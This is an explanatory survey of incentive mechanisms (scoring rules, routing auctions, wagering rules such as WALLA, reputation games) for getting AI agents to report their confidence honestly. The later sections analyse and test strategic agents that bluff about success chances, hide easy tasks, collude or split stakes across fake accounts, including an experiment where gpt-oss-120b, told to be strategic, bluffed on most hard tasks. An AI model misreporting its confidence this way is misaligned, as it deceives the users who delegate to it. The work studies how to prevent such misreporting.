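The standard solution is to choose at random, so that every option might be tested, and to scale up the scores of unlikely options, as the audits do. A coordinator might give the highest reporter a 90% chance and the other two 5% each. In the example, this would lower its accuracy from 70% to 68.5%, and whenever it picked a 5% option it would have to multiply that agent's score by 20. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects that this means knowingly choosing options with worse forecasts, and proposes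 asking experts to forecast some observable stand-in for the outcome instead. The decision maker can score those forecasts whatever it decides, so it can always choose the best option.

Another method for a single task needs only the winner's result. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) use it in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* to decide which company's model should answer a query. Each provider submits its chance of giving an acceptable answer and its cost. The coordinator scores each provider by multiplying that chance by the value of a good answer, V, and subtracting the cost, then picks the provider with the highest score. It pays the winner V if the answer is acceptable and nothing if it isn't, and subtracts the runner-up's score in both cases. Losing providers get nothing.

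With V = 1, no costs and the same three agents, the second agent wins. It gains 0.4 if its answer is acceptable and loses 0.6 if it isn't, so its expected gain is 0.1. If the first agent wins by reporting 0.75, its expected payoff is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The Clarke charge adds the same 0.1 in the pivot mechanism. With a perfect evaluator, Chen and colleagues' rule is the same as the one Porter and colleagues proposed.

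The payment has to depend on the result because the agents are hiding their chances of success. If they hid only their costs, the coordinator could set payments that keep reports honest before seeing any answer. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for chains of linked tasks, with payments that depend on the reported costs and the work assigned. A provider's cost affects what it must be paid but not how good its answer is. Porter and colleagues point out that ordinary auction payments fail for success probabilities because the value the coordinator receives depends on the agents' private information.

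The auction doesn't score the winner's report, so the second agent gets the same payoff from any report above 0.6. It reports 0.7 only because it doesn't know in advance what the others will report. Chen and colleagues also assume the slot has no value beyond the payment. If winning brought an outside benefit worth more than 0.1, such as publicity, the first agent would gain by reporting 0.75.

In this auction, a provider's best report reflects its chance of satisfying the evaluator that checks its answer, so a model whose wrong answers look convincing would truthfully report a high figure. Chen and colleagues show that the loss in overall value grows at most in proportion to the errors of the evaluator and the providers. Rivals' bids may also reveal information, for example that a question is easy. If those bids could change a provider's belief by at most 0.05, the provider could gain at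 most 0.05V by misreporting.

In tests on RouterBench, which contains recorded answers and costs for 11 language models, the auction gave a better balance of quality and cost than five routers that make their own predictions. It scored 0.805 on a coding test, where the best rival got 0.775, and 0.673 on GSM8K, where the best rival got 0.656. On four other tests its lead was 0.005 or less. The bids came from small neural networks trained to predict whether each model would answer correctly, not to win by exaggerating. The results support letting providers predict their own success, but the tests didn't examine whether the payments would keep a strategic provider honest.

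## Betting on one's own prediction

In the schemes so far, each agent reports a single number for how sure it is, and that number also determines how much influence the agent gets. With betting, each agent instead reports two numbers, a probability r for an outcome and a stake w on that prediction. The coordinator averages the probabilities, using the stakes as weights. Once the outcome is known, agents that predicted well relative to the others win points and the rest lose them.

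A stake separate from the reported probability is useful because an agent can be unsure of an outcome and still know more about it than the other agents. Suppose one agent has examined a coin and found it fair, while another has only heard that it nearly always lands heads. The first reports 0.5 and the second 0.9, so a coordinator that weights agents by confidence follows the second. If they bet, the first can report 0.5 with a large stake.

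### The weighted-score rule

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed a rule under which agent i's profit is

w_i × (S_i − the average score of all agents, weighted by their stakes)

where S_i is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score. Suppose three agents each stake 10 and predict 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for an event. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.96, 0.84 and 0.51, with an average of 0.77. The first two agents gain 1.9 and 0.7, and the third loses 2.6. The losers pay the winners, and no agent can lose more than it staked.

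Lambert and colleagues prove that the rule has seven properties.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Budget-balanced | Profits and losses sum to zero |
| Anonymous | Payouts don't depend on who the agents are |
| Truthful | An agent expects the most from reporting its belief |
| Normal | If an agent raises its expected payout by changing its report, no other agent's rises |
| Sybilproof | An agent gains nothing by splitting its stake among fake accounts |
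| Individually rational | By its own belief, an honest agent never expects to lose |
| Monotonic | A larger stake increases an expected profit or an expected loss |

They also show that only rules of this form have the first five properties, provided that payouts vary smoothly with the reports.

An agent's own score, S_i, is part of the average, so its profit multiplies S_i by w_i(1 − w_i/W), where W is the total staked. In the example, this multiplier is 10 × 2/3, or about 6.7. Since the multiplier is positive, the agent does best by maximising its expected score, which means reporting its belief. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) explains that the agent's net payoff is a strictly proper score of its prediction.

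### Why the best stake is all or nothing

The stake is much less informative than the prediction. Suppose an agent expects its score to beat the others' average by A, and the others have staked T in total. Its expected profit is

A × wT ÷ (w + T)

With A = 0.1 and T = 20, a stake of 5 earns 0.40 on average, a stake of 20 earns 1.00 and a stake of 100 earns 1.67. Average profit keeps rising with the stake, so the agent should stake as much as the rules allow. If A is negative, every stake loses on average, so the agent should stake nothing.

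An agent with an advantage of 0.01 therefore stakes as much as one with an advantage of 0.3. A coordinator that uses the stakes as weights learns which agents expect to beat the average but not by how much. However, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) point out in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* that a stake between the limits can be best when the other agents' stakes depend on what they know.

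### When agents learn from one another

The argument for honesty treats the multiplier w_i(1 − w_i/W) as a constant, but W depends on how much the other agents bet, and they may bet more when they know more. If they tend to bet heavily when an event is not going to happen, a large W is evidence against the event. An agent's own score also affects its payoff more when W is large, so its best report shifts slightly from its actual belief towards what it would believe if it knew W was large.

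Lambert and colleagues illustrate this in the 2014 paper with an event that has a 0.5 chance of happening. One agent knows nothing and stakes 1 for the fun of betting. Another always knows the outcome and stakes 10. A third gets a signal that sometimes proves the event will not happen, and it stakes 10 only when it has that proof. The stakes therefore total 21 in some of the cases where the event does not happen, and 11 in all others. The uninformed agent's score is multiplied by 20/21 in the first case and 10/11 in the second, so its best report is 42/85, or 0.494, although it believes 0.5.

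This bias is small and shrinks at least in proportion to the number of agents. It disappears if beliefs are immutable, meaning that no agent would change its mind after seeing what the others do. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explicitly includes this condition when it restates the 2008 uniqueness result for equal stakes.

Shared beliefs can also stop agents from betting at all. Lambert and colleagues (2008) cite a theorem of Milgrom and Stokey about agents that start from the same prior beliefs, update them rationally and know this about one another. Such agents should not bet when one's gain is another's loss, because an offer to bet suggests that the agent making it has better information. Human gamblers rarely meet these conditions, but copies of one language model that have read different documents may come closer.

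### A charge on the stake

Luo and colleagues change the payout to make the stake informative and to keep predictions honest when agents learn from one another. Their rule, WALLA, pays each agent

w(S − b − cw)

Here b is a baseline score that depends only on the other agents' predictions and stakes, and c is a positive constant. An agent's expected payout is

w(E[S] − E[b]) − cw²

where E stands for the average the agent expects.

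Only E[S] depends on the agent's prediction. Since S is strictly proper, honesty is a dominant strategy for any positive stake. If the agent learns something from the others, its best report is its updated belief. The bias in the older rule does not arise, because the multiplier on the score is now the agent's own stake.

To find the best stake, let A = E[S] − E[b] be the expected advantage. The payout is wA − cw², and its slope is A − 2cw. The slope falls as w rises and reaches zero at

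w = A ÷ (2c)

so this is the best stake when A is positive. If A is zero or negative, any positive stake loses on average and the best stake is zero.

An agent that assigns an outcome a probability of 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. If it expects a baseline of 0.74, its advantage is 0.10, and with c = 0.5 its best stake is also 0.10.

| Stake | Expected gain before the charge | Charge | Expected payout |
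|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.00500 | 0.00500 |
| 0.15 | 0.0150 | 0.01125 | 0.00375 |
| 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.02000 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.0500 | 0.12500 | −0.07500 |

If the agent reported 0.95 instead of 0.8, its expected score would drop by 0.0225. Its best stake would then be 0.0775, so exaggerating its prediction would reduce its influence as well as its score.

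The agent could still exaggerate its stake. Suppose each unit staked brings it influence worth 0.05 outside the game. Its best stake is then (0.10 + 0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 0.15, rather than 0.10. The agent still does best by predicting honestly, as long as the outside benefit depends only on the stake. The unmodelled benefit therefore distorts the weights, whereas under Top-K selection it distorted the confidence report.

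The stake also depends on what agents believe about each other. An agent that holds its belief fixed always expects its own prediction to score best, so its expected advantage is the average squared gap between its prediction and the others'. Suppose two agents predict 0.5 and a third predicts 0.9. With c = 0.5 and the others' average score as the baseline, the equilibrium stakes are 0.099 for each of the two and 0.160 for the dissenter. (This example and the small ones below apply the published formulas and do not come from the paper.) The dissenter gets 45% of the weight, even if its 0.9 is overconfident, and the combined forecast is 0.68 instead of the 0.63 from a simple average. The stakes can reflect expertise instead of disagreement only if agents know how often they have been right when others disagreed with them.

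### Two baselines

The proofs hold for any baseline that the agent cannot affect, and Luo and colleagues offer two. WALLA I averages the other agents' scores, weighted by their stakes. WALLA II averages their predictions in the same way and then scores the average.

WALLA I is normal but allows arbitrage, a profit whatever happens. Suppose two agents with equal stakes predict 0.9 and 0.5. Their average score, which serves as the baseline, is 0.87 if the event happens and 0.47 if it doesn't. A newcomer that knows nothing about the event can report the average prediction, 0.7, and score 0.91 or 0.51. This beats the baseline by 0.04 either way, and a stake of 0.04 earns the newcomer 0.0008. WALLA II instead uses the score of the average prediction as the baseline, so this profit disappears.

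WALLA II is not normal, because an agent can gain when a rival's prediction improves. In a counterexample adapted from the paper, an agent believes 0.5, one rival predicts 1 with a stake of 1, and another predicts 0 with a stake of 2. The rivals' weighted average is 1/3, which gives the agent an expected advantage of 0.028. If the first rival improves its prediction to 0.5, its error no longer offsets the second rival's, so the average drops to 1/6 and the agent's expected advantage rises to 0.111.

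Neither variant balances its budget, but both limit how much the coordinator can lose. With the Brier score and c = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 points per question, however many agents take part and however much they stake. Raising c to 5 reduces the limit to 0.05. It also divides every best stake by ten, which leaves the agents' shares of the total, and therefore the combined forecast, unchanged. But it weakens the incentive, since the agent in the table would expect a payout of 0.0005 instead of 0.005.

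### How the models learned to stake

In their experiments, Luo and colleagues leave each language model unchanged and attach a small neural network that sets the stake. After the model reads the question and any private document, the network computes the stake from the activations in the model's last layer. The prediction comes from the model's own probabilities for the possible answers.

After each question, an agent can calculate its advantage by dividing its payout by its stake w and adding cw. With c = 0.5, a stake of 0.10 and a payout of 0.015 imply an advantage of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, so the best stake in hindsight was 0.20. The network learns to predict these hindsight stakes without using the other agents' predictions or stakes.

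This training method encourages agents to stake too much. Suppose an agent beats the baseline by 0.3 half the time and falls short by 0.3 the other half. It has no advantage on average and should stake nothing. But a stake can't be negative, so its hindsight figures are 0.3 and 0. A network that minimises squared error learns to stake their average, 0.15. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method pushes stakes towards zero less strongly than direct training on the loss would, and say that this encourages agents to keep taking part.

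The payouts are consistent with overstaking. On MMLU, all four models in one experiment lost points on average, although each would have broken even by staking nothing. Two of them lost 0.0045 and 0.0069 points per question, and the other two had losses within the margin of error. The learned stakes were therefore not an equilibrium, at least on those questions.

### How well the stakes worked

Luo and colleagues used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. They compared WALLA with several other ways of setting the weights. SelfCertainty favours a model whose probabilities are far from uniform, and PackLLM favours one that assigns the prompt a high probability. RouteLLM trains a central router, which in some tests could also read the private documents. StackedGen trains one network on the activations of all the models, so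 it has more information than any decentralised method.

Some tests used copies of one model and gave a relevant document to a single copy, chosen at random for each question. On PubMedQA, a set of yes-no questions about medical research, Aloe was right 87.57% of the time with the document and 63.10% without it. In BayesX, a synthetic forecasting test, the starting probability is 0.1 or 0.9 and the evidence often moves the correct forecast closer to 0.5, so the informed copy of Gemma 2 is the less confident one. The forecast error below is the average gap from the correct probability, in percentage points.

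| Method | PubMedQA accuracy (%), 4 copies | PubMedQA accuracy (%), 8 copies | BayesX error, 4 copies | BayesX error, 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 71.66 | 67.20 | 32.96 | 40.76 |
| SelfCertainty | 79.23 | 76.92 | 43.99 | 44.59 |
| PackLLM | 85.22 | 81.71 | 30.70 | 39.93 |
| RouteLLM with the documents | 87.48 | 87.50 | 3.75 | 5.27 |
| WALLA I | 87.00 | 87.09 | 8.69 | 24.01 |

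On PubMedQA, WALLA nearly matched a router that could read the documents. On BayesX, weighting by confidence did worse than weighting equally, as in the coin example, and WALLA did far better than either. But WALLA's error almost tripled as the group grew from 4 to 12 copies, while StackedGen's only rose from 6.45 to 7.93. The informed copy always had the largest stake, so the growing error probably comes from the small stakes of the eleven uninformed copies adding up.

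In another test, the four different models answered multiple-choice questions without private documents. The questions came from MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The stakes for ARC-Challenge came from networks trained on MMLU.

| Method | MedMCQA (%) | MMLU (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.77 | 87.18 | 90.43 |
| Equal weights | 76.45 | 85.15 | 87.39 |
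| SelfCertainty | 74.42 | 86.58 | 89.22 |
| RouteLLM | 81.70 | 86.85 | 90.61 |
| StackedGen | 82.66 | 87.09 | 90.35 |
| WALLA I | 81.17 | 86.78 | 89.89 |

WALLA beat the best single model only on MedMCQA, where that model was Aloe and Gemma 2 was badly overconfident. On the other two tests, WALLA and StackedGen scored slightly below Gemma 2 alone, and RouteLLM beat Gemma 2 only on ARC-Challenge, by 0.18 points.

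SelfCertainty was less accurate than WALLA on all three tests, but its weights were better at identifying the best model for each question. Some of that advantage comes from the measure, because when every model is right, the most confident one has the best Brier score. Removing the questions that all the models answered correctly reduced the advantage but did not eliminate it. On MedMCQA, weighting by confidence seems to have favored the best model more often but to have hurt accuracy more when it favored a bad one.

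When Luo and colleagues gave one of the four models a relevant abstract and another an irrelevant one, WALLA answered 81.15% of PubMedQA questions correctly, compared with 77.02% for PackLLM, 77.89% for RouteLLM and 84.38% for StackedGen. When they provided only the relevant abstract, PackLLM scored 83.60% and WALLA 82.11%. PackLLM seems to have distinguished poorly between useful and useless documents.

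Correcting the models' probabilities before they bet raised WALLA's accuracy with both abstracts to 87.19%, although StackedGen did not get the same correction. Calibration can also help an individual agent. Calibrating only Gemma 2 cut its average loss on MedMCQA from 0.0093 to 0.0045 per question. But calibrating all four models made the combined MedMCQA forecast more accurate and less calibrated, raising its calibration error from 0.076 to 0.106.

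None of these tests included an agent that tried to cheat. The predictions came directly from the unchanged models, so the agents could not misreport them. The results show that learned stakes make useful weights, but only the proof supports the claim that WALLA keeps strategic agents honest.

### A market with fictional money

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) reports a pilot in which language models chose their own stakes. Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, then predicted whether each answer would be right. The predicting models saw the questions and a short description of each answering model, without its name.

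In the control condition, the forecasters answered only yes or no. In the betting condition, they also started with 1,000,000 "LLMCoin" and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. A forecaster could not stake more than its balance in a round. Each run had four rounds of 25 questions, with results given after each round, and there were nine runs in each condition.

Betting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The stakes tracked accuracy more clearly.

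| Stake in LLMCoin | Bets | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0 |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1 |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8 |

Part of this pattern comes from the design. With 150 bets in the first round and a balance of 1,000,000, a forecaster could stake at most 6,667 per bet on average. By the last round, the average balance of 4.3 million allowed about 28,700. Accuracy also rose over the rounds, from 75.3% to 87.2%, so stakes and accuracy would have risen together even if each forecaster had bet the same amount on every question within a round. In one run, Qwen staked a single coin on all 150 first-round predictions, which accounts for about a sixth of the smallest bets. But the stakes do seem to contain some information about confidence, because these effects cannot explain why the largest bets were right 98.8% of the time, well above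 the last round's average.

Forecasters improved more over the rounds with betting, by 12.0 percentage points compared with 2.9 in the control condition (p = 0.011), though the betting runs had started about 4 points lower. They could have learned a simple pattern, since four of the answering models were right at least 90% of the time and the other two were right 22% and 38%. A forecaster that always bet on the four and against the two would have been right 86.2% of the time.

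LLMCoin has no value outside the prompt. In game-theoretic terms it can still be a payoff if the model acts to maximise it, and the forecasters were instructed to do that. At even odds, an agent that gives its prediction a 0.6 chance of being right expects to gain 0.2 coins for every coin it stakes, so a risk-neutral agent would bet the maximum on its surest predictions for as long as its balance allowed. In the first round, that would mean about ten bets of 100,000 and one coin on each of the others. The forecasters spread their stakes much more evenly, which suggests that they maximised LLMCoin only loosely.

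The models may have been avoiding risk, or following the human habit of betting more when surer. Either way, the payoff rule alone does not explain why they varied their stakes. Todasco did not ask the control group for probabilities, so the pilot cannot show whether a stake is a better signal than plainly stated confidence.

### What betting requires

Someone eventually has to learn the outcome to settle the bets, but one observation settles every bet on a question. In the selection schemes, the coordinator had to check each agent's answer separately. Agents can only bet on outcomes the coordinator has defined in advance, such as the options in a multiple-choice test. For an essay or a long piece of code, they would be predicting a judge's verdict, like the bidders in the query auction.

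The proofs also assume that agents are risk-neutral. The agent that believes 0.8 could expect a baseline of 0.74 because the others all predict about 0.48. With its best stake of 0.10, it gains 0.018 if the event happens and loses 0.046 if it doesn't. A cautious agent can reduce this spread by staking less, but also by moving its prediction towards 0.48, which makes the report dishonest. Lambert and colleagues argue in the 2008 paper that risk neutrality is reasonable when the amounts are small.

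Collusion is harder to rule out, because agents with different beliefs can gain by coordinating their reports. According to that paper, a group of agents maximises its joint payout under the weighted-score rule only when every member is honest, but this holds only if the members share one belief. If two agents with equal stakes believe 0.9 and 0.5, they can both report 0.7, which raises the sum of their scores by 0.08 whether or not the event happens. In a group of three, their gain would come out of the third agent's payout, and the coordinator would not see that the two disagreed.

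WALLA also lacks the older rule's protection against fake accounts, because its charge grows with the square of the stake. Suppose that, under WALLA I, the agent with an advantage of 0.10 faces others whose stakes total 0.3. With one account, it stakes 0.10 and has an expected payoff of 0.0050. With two accounts that make the same prediction, it can stake 0.067 on each and expect 0.0065 in total, if the others do not adjust. Its influence also grows, because its total stake is now 0.134. With enough accounts, the charge almost disappears, and the best total stake is again the most the rules allow. A coordinator that uses WALLA therefore needs to know which agents belong to the same owner.

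## Repeated delegation and a reputation for honesty

Scores, charges and bets work only if a coordinator can tie an agent's payoff to its accuracy. A person who hires an AI agent often can't do this. She reads the agent's reported confidence, decides whether to hand over the task, and pays the same fee whether the agent succeeds or fails. The agent's only reason to be honest is that she may not hire it again.

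Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send and commit the sender to nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the sender of such messages reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose an agent's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The user wants her reliance on the agent to equal that chance, while the agent wants it to be 0.12 higher. According to the solutions in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of model honesty, the agent can at best reveal whether its chance is above or below 0.26, and the user then sets her reliance at 0.63 or 0.13. The cutoff is 0.26 because an agent with that chance wants a reliance of 0.38, which is equally far from both. With a bias of 0.04 instead of 0.12 there can be four ranges, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the messages carry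 no information. An agent paid for every delegation is more biased still, because it wants the task even when it expects to fail, so its report gives no information to a user who knows this and meets it only once.

A reputation is what others believe about an agent's lasting traits, given its record. It can make reports informative again if the user thinks some agents are honest by nature, because a self-interested agent may imitate the honest ones so that the user will believe it later. Arghal and colleagues cite a 1985 model by Sobel in which a sender communicates more honestly to build credibility. They also cite a model by Ely and Välimäki in which reputation does harm, because a mechanic's efforts to look good can lead customers to stop hiring him altogether.

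### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues' Confidence Game has one reporting agent and one principal, a user who needs a task done in each of two rounds. She can do it herself, which takes effort e and always works, or delegate it to the agent for a smaller fee c and risk failure. A completed task is worth r to her (r here is a reward, not a report). The agent earns c whenever she delegates.

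Agents differ in ability and honesty, two lasting traits that the user cannot see. An able agent finds more tasks easy than a less able one does. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic agent reports whatever brings in the most fees. In each round the agent learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, and therefore whether its chance of success is high or low. It reports one of these two chances, and the user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. She has to delegate to see whether the agent succeeds. Otherwise she learns nothing beyond the report.

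The user starts with one belief about how likely the agent is to be honest and another about how likely it is to be capable, and she updates both by Bayes' rule.

### When the user delegates

If the agent's chance of success is p, the user expects rp − c from delegating and gets r − e from doing the task herself. Delegating is better when rp − c > r − e, which means

p > 1 − (e − c)/r

Suppose r = 10, e = 6 and c = 2, so the cutoff is 0.6. The agent's chance is 0.9 on an easy task and 0.3 on a hard one. The user expects 7 from delegating an easy task and 1 from delegating a hard one, compared with 4 from doing either herself. (This example applies the published formulas and does not come from the paper.)

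Suppose also that the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and the task equally likely to be easy or hard. Every strategic agent bluffs, meaning that it reports 0.9 on hard tasks too. Out of 100 tasks, 50 are easy and bring a high report. Another 25 are hard tasks facing strategic agents, which also bring a high report. The last 25 are hard tasks facing honest agents, which bring a low one. The chance of success after a high report is therefore

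(50 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.3) ÷ 75 = 0.7

This is above the cutoff, so the user delegates even though she knows that a third of the high reports are bluffs.

Arghal and colleagues summarise this calculation in a trust index, the probability that the task is easy divided by the probability that the task is hard and the agent strategic. It gives the odds that a high report is genuine if every strategic agent bluffs. The user trusts high reports when the index is at least

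(cutoff − low chance) ÷ (high chance − cutoff)

In the example, the index is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 and the required level is 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1. If only 30% of tasks were easy, the index would drop to 0.3 ÷ 0.35, or 0.86. A high report would then mean a 0.58 chance of success, and the user would do every task herself.

### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it reports high confidence on any task if doing so earns it the fee.

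The agent's best choice in the first round is less obvious, because a failure could cost it its next fee. Suppose the user expects honest reports from everyone. She takes every high report as proof of an easy task, and one easy task in ten fails anyway. If a bluffing agent fails, she blames bad luck, so bluffing does not damage the agent's reputation for honesty.

An honest low report, on the other hand, damages the agent's reputation for ability. Suppose able agents find 80% of tasks easy, less able ones find 20% easy, and the user thinks the two equally likely. A high report raises her belief that the agent is able from 0.5 to 0.8, and a low report lowers it to 0.2. After a low report, even a high report in the last round would lead her to expect a success chance of only 0.59, so she would not delegate then either. A strategic agent with a hard task earns both fees if it bluffs and neither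 if it is honest, so it bluffs, which contradicts the user's expectation of honesty.

Arghal and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When the user expects honesty, she learns nothing more about the agent from a task's outcome, so a high report is worth the same to the agent whether the task is hard or easy. The agent therefore can't strictly prefer to report high on easy tasks and low on hard ones.

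### How often a strategic agent bluffs

If the user expects every strategic agent to bluff, failures do count against the agent. The table shows the user's beliefs in the example after each possible observation in the first round.

| First round | Belief that the agent is honest | Belief that it is able | Chance of success after a high report in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet played | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
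| High report, success | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| High report, failure | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Low report | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Beliefs about an agent's honesty and its ability can move in opposite directions. A low report proves that the agent is honest, because only honest agents send one, but it also suggests that the agent is not very able. A success after a high report suggests ability but slightly lowers the belief in honesty, since strategic agents send high reports more often than honest agents do.

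An agent loses this reputation the first time it fails. A strategic agent with a hard task can report low confidence, giving up the current fee but making sure of the next one. Or it can bluff, collecting a fee now and keeping the next one only if it succeeds, which has a chance of 0.3. If the agent puts weight δ on the first fee and 1 − δ on the second, bluffing is better when δ > 0.7(1 − δ), or δ > 0.41. Arghal and colleagues call this the myopia threshold. In general, an agent is past it when δ ÷ (1 − δ) is greater than its chance of failing a hard task.

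Past the threshold, strategic agents bluff on every hard task. Below it, if they all bluffed, each would do better to be honest and wait for the next fee. But if they were always honest, the user would have no reason to punish failures, and each agent would gain by bluffing. In equilibrium they therefore bluff just often enough that, after a failure, the user is indifferent between trusting the agent and dropping it. In the example, they bluff on 41% of hard tasks. If δ = 0.25, the user forgives a failure 52% of the time, so bluffing and honesty are each worth 1.5 to an agent with a hard task.

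A more patient agent doesn't bluff any less below the threshold. The bluffing rate depends only on what it takes to leave the user indifferent after a failure, and greater patience just means that she forgives more often. Greater trust, however, increases bluffing, because a user who thinks the agent is probably honest blames more of its failures on luck. For an agent below the threshold, the example gives these rates:

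| Share of agents that are honest | Hard tasks on which a strategic agent bluffs | Hard tasks reported as easy, all agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 21% |
| 60% | 55% | 22% |
| 70% | 77% | 23% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |

Between 50% and 70%, adding honest agents doesn't reduce the number of bluffs at all, because the remaining strategic agents bluff more.

Once the belief that the agent is honest passes 0.76, the agent's reputation is robust, meaning that it is still trusted after a failure. A strategic agent then loses nothing by bluffing, so it always bluffs, however patient it is.

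There is also an exposed region, where the user trusts the agent at first but stops trusting it once she has delegated on a high report, even if the agent succeeds. This can happen when she thinks the agent is honest but unlikely to be able. In one of Arghal and colleagues' cases, she gives it a 0.85 chance of being honest and a 0.025 chance of being able. Honest agents of this kind seldom report high, so a high report suggests a bluff. If every strategic agent bluffs, a high report lowers her belief in the agent's honesty to about 0.55, and a success raises it only to 0.78. An agent that bluffs here is certain to lose the next fee, so it always bluffs only if the first fee matters more to it than the second.

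### When an agent hides an easy task

The user learns nothing about a task she doesn't delegate, so an agent that expects to fail may want her not to delegate it. In some equilibria, strategic agents therefore reverse the usual meaning of the reports, giving low confidence for easy tasks and often high confidence for hard ones.

In one of the paper's cases, the success chances are 0.85 and 0.15, and the cutoff is 0.6. The user gives the agent a 0.3 chance of being honest and a 0.7 chance of being able, and δ is 0.25. Strategic agents report low on every easy task and high on 58% of hard ones. The chance of success is then 0.61 after a low report and 0.53 after a high one, so the user delegates only after low reports. Strategic agents sometimes report high on a hard task so that the user won't delegate it and see them fail.

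Honest agents report high on every easy task, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber the honest ones. Under-reporting therefore requires a belief below one half that the agent is honest. Even then it isn't inevitable, because at the beliefs in this case there is also an equilibrium in which the user trusts high reports and strategic agents bluff in the ordinary way.

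### What the proofs assume

The results cover two rounds and only some of the possible equilibria. Arghal and colleagues exclude any equilibrium whose last round leaves both players worse off than another equilibrium would. Without this restriction, the user could respond to a high report by refusing all work in the last round, even though both players would do better if she didn't. In one of their examples, that threat makes honest first-round reports an equilibrium, but only because the agent is then exactly indifferent between its two reports. The last-round result doesn't need the restriction.

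They also assume that able and less able strategic agents follow the same rule. The user considers only the current round's payoff, so she never delegates a task just to test the agent.

The limit of two rounds probably matters most. Arghal and colleagues suggest treating the second round as a stand-in for the whole future, with δ as the weight on the current fee. But a long record gives the user more evidence than two rounds can. In the example, an honest agent succeeds on 90% of the tasks it reports as easy and a constant bluffer on 60%. Over 20 such tasks, the honest agent would average 18 successes and the bluffer 12. A user who still trusts an agent after one failure might not after eight, so the prediction that trusted agents always bluff is less secure in a long relationship.

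### Coordinating models and competing agents

Arghal and colleagues do not solve the game for a coordinating model or for several agents, but their formulas suggest what would change.

If the principal is a coordinating model, e becomes the tokens or time it would spend doing the task itself, and the cutoff still applies as long as the model makes trade-offs and updates its beliefs as the user does. If the coordinator would succeed at the task with probability s, the cutoff becomes s − (e − c)/r. With s = 0.8 in the example, the cutoff drops from 0.6 to 0.4, so the coordinator delegates more readily and strategic agents can bluff more before losing its trust. Unlike the user in this game, a coordinator may also be able to test agents it turned down or reward accuracy with the scoring rules described earlier.

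When several agents compete, the user's alternative to hiring one is to hire another. Suppose two agents charge the same fee, and a high report means a 0.7 chance of success from the first and 0.8 from the second. If both report high, the first loses the task, even though the user would have hired it rather than do the work herself. An agent that fails once can also fall behind a rival while still above the old cutoff, so a reputation that was robust may become fragile, which discourages patient agents from bluffing.

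Competition can also encourage bluffing by making a good reputation less valuable. If an agent expects a new rival to take half of its future work, it has half as much to lose, and the myopia threshold in the example falls from 0.41 to 0.26. Which effect is larger would depend on the case.

### A language model in the agent's role

To see how a model would play, Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told it that it was strategic and able, that its payoff was its fees, and that its chance of success on the current task was 0.85 or 0.15, depending on the task. The prompt described the user as rational and stated her beliefs about the agent. They tried 25 combinations of beliefs with each of four values of δ, and in each of these 100 situations they asked for 20 first-round reports on each kind of task.

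The model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98.3% of easy ones. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations, so the average does not come from a few extreme cases. The table compares its bluffing rates with the equilibrium rates. The myopia threshold here is δ = 0.46.

| User's initial trust | | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
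| Robust | Model | 0.550 | 0.643 | 0.583 | 0.750 |
| | Equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fragile | Model | 0.572 | 0.589 | 0.533 | 0.689 |
| | Equilibrium | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 1 |
| None | Model | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.461 | 0.533 |

At δ = 0.65, an agent that the user trusts should always bluff, whether that trust is robust or fragile. The model bluffed 71.6% of the time. With a robust reputation and a lower δ, it should also have always bluffed, but it did so in only 55% to 64% of cases.

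The close match in the fragile row is probably a coincidence. The equilibrium rate of 0.567 is an average over nine combinations of beliefs, with rates from 0.14 to 0.93. The model's rates for the same combinations stayed between 0.52 and 0.62. The model bluffed more once δ passed the threshold, as the equilibrium predicts for fragile reputations, but it showed the same increase with robust ones, where δ should make no difference.

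The researchers trace the shortfall to the model's beliefs about the user. Before the model chose a report, they asked it to state the payoff it expected from each one, in this round and the next. Where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's figures implied a 0.678 chance of delegation. Where its reputation was robust and the next fee was guaranteed, it expected 44% of that fee. Its choices were sensible given these figures, since it chose the report with the higher stated value 95.2% of the time when the two values differed. But it stated the values in the same reply as the report, so some of them may be justifications for a choice it was already going to make.

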